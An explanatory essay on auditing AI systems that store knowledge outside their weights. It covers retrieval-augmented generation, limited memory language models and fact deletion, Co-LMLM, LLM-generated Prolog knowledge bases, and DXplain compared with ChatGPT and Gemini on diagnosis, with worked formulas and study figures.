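Several designs move more of an assistant's knowledge out of its weights and into stored text. Some assistants search documents before they answer. Others use a network trained to look facts up instead of memorising them, or a language model that writes facts for a conventional inference engine. An auditor can read the store in all of these designs, but a network still writes the stored text or uses it to answer.

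### From a search to a cited answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds search results to a language model's input. Suppose the pharmacy replaces its rules with a language model and a collection of medicine leaflets, and a customer on warfarin asks whether aspirin is safe for a headache. The assistant works like this:

1. In advance, software cuts the leaflets into passages and computes an embedding for each.
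2. It computes an embedding for the question and compares it with those of the passages.
3. It copies the closest passages into the model's input, each with a number.
4. The model answers that aspirin raises the risk of bleeding, and cites passage 1.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity = q·d / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's embedding and d is the passage's. If each embedding had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a warfarin passage at (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A hay fever passage at (4, −3) would score 0, so the software would leave it out.

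A log of these steps proves that the model received the warfarin passage, but not that the answer came from it. The training data probably contained the same warning many times, so the model might have given it anyway. The model also generates the citation, so it can cite a passage that it didn't use or that doesn't match the answer.

*Chain of Prompts and Memories for Accessible Symbolic Applications* (Billi, Parenti and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that explains the output of CrossJustice, a rule-based legal reasoner, in ordinary English. A retrieval log can verify only which pieces of memory the software supplied, although the paper claims that retrieval lets people verify "which pieces of memory have been used to generate a response". Comparing the English explanation with CrossJustice's output is a better safeguard, and a lawyer can do this because CrossJustice applies the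 legal rules itself.

An auditor can test whether a passage mattered by removing it and asking again. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) reports scores with and without retrieved text for a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights. When completing short factual statements, the model got 28.4% right alone and 75.8% right with four Wikipedia articles in its input, so the articles must have changed its answer on nearly half of the statements. But it could already complete many of the others, and a log would look the same whether or not the model needed the articles. The articles helped much less with writing biographies, where the share of correct claims rose from 15.2% to 20.1%. Zhao and colleagues observed that small models often struggle to use retrieved text and can be distracted by irrelevant parts of it.

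### Training a network to look facts up

An ordinary model with RAG still has all the facts it learned in training. Zhao and colleagues tried to keep specific facts out of the weights from the start, using a design now known as a limited memory language model.

GPT-4o first marked the facts in 1,000 documents. A smaller model, trained on these examples, then did the same for a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens. This produced a database of 54.6 million entries, such as (Napoleon, birthplace) → Ajaccio, and a new version of the training text with a database query and its result inserted where each fact occurs.

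They then trained a network on the new text, with one change to the usual method. Training normally reduces a loss that adds up how badly the network predicts each token:

loss = −Σ ln p(token)

Here p(token) is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Zhao and colleagues left the database results out of the sum. Suppose the network gives an ordinary word a probability of 0.5 and the result "Ajaccio" a probability of 0.001. In normal training, these tokens would add 0.69 and 6.91 to the loss, so training would strongly push the network to make "Ajaccio" more likely. Leaving out the second term makes training less likely to lead the network to memorise the birthplace, but the network still learns to write the query and continue the sentence from the result.

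When the trained model writes a query, software finds the entry whose embedding is most similar to the query's and inserts that entry's value into the text. A model of this kind with 382 million weights wrote biographies in which 31.9% of the claims were correct. A model of the same size, trained on the same text in the usual way, scored 14.0%, and Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, scored 34.0%.

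With the database switched off, the small model's score fell to 12.8%. The model still completed 38.5% of short factual statements correctly, compared with 58.1% with the database. Some completions are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence, but Zhao and colleagues accept that some knowledge remains in the weights.

In these assistants, deleting a fact means deleting its database entry. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a benchmark of 200 invented authors. They removed the entries for 5% of the data and compared the answers with those of a model that had never learned about those authors. The answers showed no statistically significant difference, and performance on everything else stayed the same. A leading method that deletes facts by changing the model's weights made the model worse at other questions.

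Editing should be just as simple, and Zhao and colleagues suggest testing it on existing benchmarks. But a database of separate entries doesn't solve ripple effects. If someone changes the Eiffel Tower's city to Rome, the entry that gives its country as France will stay the same unless a rule connects the two.

### The capital that survived its deletion

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, examined what happens when a deleted fact still turns up in an answer. They put each question to the 382-million-weight model under three conditions:

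- the fact is in the database
- the fact is deleted, but the model can still search the database
- the fact is deleted and the search is switched off

A correct answer in the third condition suggests that the weights contain the fact. If the answer is correct in the second condition but wrong in the third, something else in the database must have supplied the fact.

They ran 12,228 tests of this kind, with questions in six styles. They used the model's own database and also built small ones on countries, politicians and sports, some designed to make deletion difficult.

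| Database | Contents | Correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Released with the model | 54.6 million entries from Wikipedia | 0.7% |
| Base | One entry for each fact | 3.7% |
| Alias | Facts under alternative names | 6.2% |
| Collision | Also similar entries with different answers | 7.2% |
| Noise | Also reworded entries with the same answer | 13.6% |

Researchers deleted the entry for the capital of the United States from a "noise" database. The model still answered "Washington, D.C.", because another entry listed it as the seat of the US government. In a "collision" database, the same deletion made the model answer "New York City", which it took from an entry for the country's largest city. Deleting a fact can therefore produce a false answer where an auditor might expect no answer.

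The percentages make deletion look more effective than it was. The model answered only about a third of the "noise" questions correctly before the deletion, so 13.6% afterward is about two-fifths of its original score. The software also had a setting that made this problem more likely, because it supplied the closest entry even when none was similar enough to the query. A stricter setting might have prevented some of these answers, but Raeesi and Roed didn't vary it.

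With the search switched off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of tests, or about 13 times. Raeesi and Roed conclude that the weights contain almost none of these facts. That's hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which the model completed 38.5% of statements without its database. The two studies used different questions and switched the search off in different ways. In an example that Raeesi and Roed print, the search returned the word "unknown". A model trained to rely on what the database returns might well repeat "unknown" even if its weights hold the answer, so the weights could contain more of these facts than the test detected.

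Their log of retrieved entries was essential for finding the cause. It showed that no copy of the deleted fact had reached the model, so similar entries were the likely source. They suggest also deleting entries that closely resemble the target, or storing each fact once and having all its alternative names point to it.

### Better answers from unreadable queries

In the original design, the log contains queries that a person can read, such as a request for Napoleon's birthplace. In the newer *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the network searches with a vector of its own activations instead of words, so a person can't read the queries. The database stores short pieces of text, each linked to its source document.

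During training, every fact comes with an English question that it answers. The network learns to make its query q similar to the embedding of the right question and different from those of other questions:

loss = −ln [exp(q·r / τ) / Σ exp(q·rᵢ / τ)]

Here r is the embedding of the right question, the sum covers all the questions in the batch, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates the questions. If there is only one wrong question, and q·r / τ is 2 for the right question and 0 for the wrong one, the fraction is e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

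With the change, a model with 360 million weights scored 46.5% on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, compared with 26.6% for a model with readable queries. The next table compares the higher-scoring model with an ordinary model of the same size.

| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM without its database |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 7.5% | 31.4% | 6.0% |
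| PopQA (obscure subjects) | 16.2% | 46.5% | 13.5% |
| SimpleQA (difficult facts) | 0.3% | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Completing factual statements | 46.3% | 47.4% | 27.4% |
| Correct claims in biographies | 10.0% | 34.2% | 18.7% |

The model clearly depends on its database for the three sets of questions but, like the earlier design, can complete many statements without it. The paper compares the model's SimpleQA score with those of much larger commercial models. This comparison favours a model with a database, because SimpleQA is meant to test what models can answer without looking anything up.

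An auditor of Co-LMLM can read the text a search returned and open its source, but can't read what the network was searching for. If a search for Napoleon's birthplace returns a date, the fault could be in the query or in the database's index. Comparing the query with a list of English questions might help the auditor tell which, since training makes the two similar.

An analysis found that most of the model's PopQA mistakes came from retrieving the wrong text. Fewer came from not searching at all, and the model rarely misused a correct result. An auditor should therefore be able to spot most of these mistakes by reading the log. Forcing the model to search before it answered raised its scores by up to 9.3 points.

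### Prolog files written by Claude and GPT-4.1

Corrections to a list of facts such as GPTKB take effect only if a program answers questions from the list. In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026) had language models write such lists in Prolog, a programming language whose built-in inference engine uses backward chaining.

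The user picks a topic, such as Plato, and the program asks the model for related concepts and how they are connected. It converts the reply into statements such as `developed_by(theory_of_forms, plato)`, then asks about each new concept in the same way. Software removes duplicates and checks the syntax, and a human expert can correct the file before anyone uses it. The number of requests is

requests = 1 + h + h² + … + hᵈ

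where h is the number of concepts per request and d the number of further rounds. With 30 concepts and one further round, that makes 31 requests, which produce about 900 statements in two minutes for an estimated $0.35.

To measure accuracy, the researchers chose 25 topics in history, literature and philosophy and checked ten random lines from each file against reference works. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 2 of 250 lines wrong, and GPT-4.1 got 1 wrong. But when the GPTKB team used GPT-4.1, an automatic judge rated 75.5% of its statements true. The difference is probably due in part to the choice of topics, since Plato and the French Revolution are much better known than most subjects in GPTKB. The Prolog files also include lines that can hardly be false, such as a declaration that something is a concept, and some of the sampled lines were program code.

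A second check compared 76 statements by GPT-4.1 with Wikidata, a public knowledge base. It confirmed 36 of them and contradicted 26. Most of the contradictions were errors in the check, which matched "Hamlet", for example, to the 1948 film instead of the play. After a manual review, the researchers judged that 24 of the 26 contradicted statements were correct, and they report an accuracy of 60 out of 62, or 96.8%. This figure leaves out the 14 statements that Wikidata neither confirmed nor contradicted. If all of those were wrong, the accuracy would be 79%.

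Errors can enter when the model recalls a fact, when it writes the fact in Prolog, or when a checker matches names. Claude's two errors were a badly formed year in a statement about Thomas Aquinas and a relation that referred to itself. Both look more like mistakes in writing the statement than false beliefs about history.

The method produces facts but hardly any if-then rules. Even `implies(a, b)` is only a stored relation until someone adds a rule that lets Prolog draw conclusions from it. Garrido-Merchán and Puente ran 25 more files without errors, but the test query only retrieved any one concept, so it didn't test inference. Someone who wanted an adviser like MYCIN would still have to write the rules and check them for conflicts and gaps.

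### DXplain against ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5

DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s, suggests diagnoses using a hand-built knowledge base. The knowledge base describes over 2,680 diseases and over 6,100 clinical findings, with weights for how strongly each finding counts for or against a disease. A doctor can click on a suggested diagnosis to see which of the patient's findings support it.

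Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, tested DXplain, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases in early 2024. The cases came from real patients and, as far as the researchers could tell, had never been published, so the language models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Newer versions have since replaced both language models.

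The language models received each case as ordinary text. DXplain accepts only terms from its own vocabulary, so three doctors marked the findings in each case and two of the researchers translated them. Each system then had to list 25 possible diagnoses.

| System | Correct diagnosis listed, without laboratory results | With laboratory results | In the top five, with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|---|
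| DXplain | 20 of 36 (56%) | 26 of 36 (72%) | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| ChatGPT-4 | 15 of 36 (42%) | 23 of 36 (64%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 of 36 (39%) | 21 of 36 (58%) | 8 of 36 (22%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers work at the laboratory that makes DXplain, but the two who translated the findings didn't know the diagnoses.

The analysis of DXplain's failures is more useful to an auditor than the scores. DXplain missed nine diagnoses in every version of the test, and the researchers could explain why. In a case of cryoglobulinemia, a blood disorder, the knowledge base didn't connect the disease with an abnormal protein in the patient's blood. In a case of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, DXplain counted the patient's three weeks of chest pain too heavily against the diagnosis. An editor can correct both entries. The researchers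 give no comparable explanation for the diagnoses that ChatGPT and Gemini missed.

Together, the language models listed six of the nine diagnoses that DXplain missed. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues suggest asking a language model for its reasons in such cases to help find errors in DXplain's knowledge base. They also report promising early work on using a language model to translate patients' notes into DXplain's vocabulary.

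Benavent, Roig-Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models rewrite the diagnostic rheumatology playbook*, describe another test, by Kremer and colleagues, on 60 cases of rare rheumatic disease. Four language models gave the exact diagnosis in 35% of cases, compared with 8.9% for three older diagnostic systems. Only ten of the cases were unpublished, so the models may have seen some of the others in training. Requiring a single exact diagnosis is also stricter than requiring the correct one to appear on a list of 25.

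### Cyc and the case for explicit knowledge

Douglas Lenat and Gary Marcus argued in 2023 that a trustworthy assistant needs explicit knowledge and a record of the steps behind its conclusions. Their main example was Cyc, a knowledge base that Lenat started in 1984. It contains millions of hand-written statements, many of them too obvious for most books to mention, such as that people can't be in two places at once.

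Cyc separates stating knowledge from reasoning with it efficiently. People write the statements in an expressive logical language, at what the designers call the epistemological level. A general-purpose reasoner would be far too slow with so many statements, so Cyc also has a heuristic level with specialised routines for common kinds of inference. For example, one statement might be that if A is inside B and B is inside C, then A is inside C. A fast routine can then follow a chain of "inside" links without consulting the general statement each time. An auditor can read the statement but also has to check that the routine is consistent with it.

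Specialists have spent decades writing and maintaining Cyc. Critics object that this work has produced few published results and that the company behind Cyc keeps most of the system private. Outsiders therefore can't easily test whether Cyc's explicit knowledge makes it more trustworthy than other systems.

Language models write statements cheaply, but people still have to check them. Garrido-Merchán and Puente paid about 35 cents for 900 statements, which an expert would need 15 hours to review at one minute each.

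Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, make a similar case for systems that combine networks with explicit rules. They argue that the explicit part lets auditors prove that a system obeys a rule, trace its decisions and correct it without retraining. They call this combination necessary for high-stakes uses. But they included only studies that propose or evaluate such combinations, so their survey can't establish that other approaches would fail.

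Explicit knowledge made it possible to find and explain the faults in MYCIN's tetracycline rule and Boston's lead-test alert, but somebody had to look for them.

### Can rules capture what language models do well?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that explicit knowledge leaves out what matters most. The central argument is a proof by contradiction:

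1. Suppose that a set of rules people can read fully describes a language model's behaviour.
2. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
3. History shows that expert systems are weaker than language models.
4. The rules therefore can't describe everything the model does, and its extra abilities must be the ones that rules can't capture.

The third step is the weak one because the expert systems people managed to write usually had only hundreds or thousands of rules, so their limits don't show what a system with billions of rules could do. In a sense, a language model is already such a system, because a computer produces its output by following exact instructions on stored numbers. Each instruction is easy to understand, but there are too many for anyone to read.

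Cheng replies that the obstacle is that separate if-then rules can't express quantities that continuously affect each other, not the number of rules. The example is Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese text who cuts up an ox with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade is, which depends on his earlier cuts.

But a rule can contain an equation, and equations routinely describe quantities that affect each other. The equations for a skilled cut might be too long for anyone to write or understand, which would again be a problem of size. Cheng regards equations as only approximations of a continuous process, but an approximation may still be good enough to predict what a system will do and to correct it.

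Even if the proof worked, it would show only that some of a model's abilities go beyond readable rules, not that all the valuable ones do. Co-LMLM became much better at answering factual questions when its developers moved facts into a readable database. Cheng accepts that partial explanations are valuable and that research can narrow the most dangerous gaps in understanding.

The historical part of the argument is stronger, because people tried for decades to write down what experts know and often failed. DXplain also needed doctors to translate each case into its vocabulary, while ChatGPT and Gemini could read the case as written. Understanding ordinary language is valuable, and nobody has written a set of rules that does it nearly as well as these models do.

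A pharmacy could combine the two approaches by having a language model read the customer's message and a rule-based engine decide which painkillers are safe. Suppose a customer writes that they take Coumadin, a brand of warfarin. If the model records "takes warfarin", the engine applies Rules 1 and 2 and rejects aspirin. If the model fails to record this, the engine applies its rules correctly to an incomplete record and gives no warning. An auditor can find the mistake by comparing the message with the recorded facts, without explaining why the model made it.
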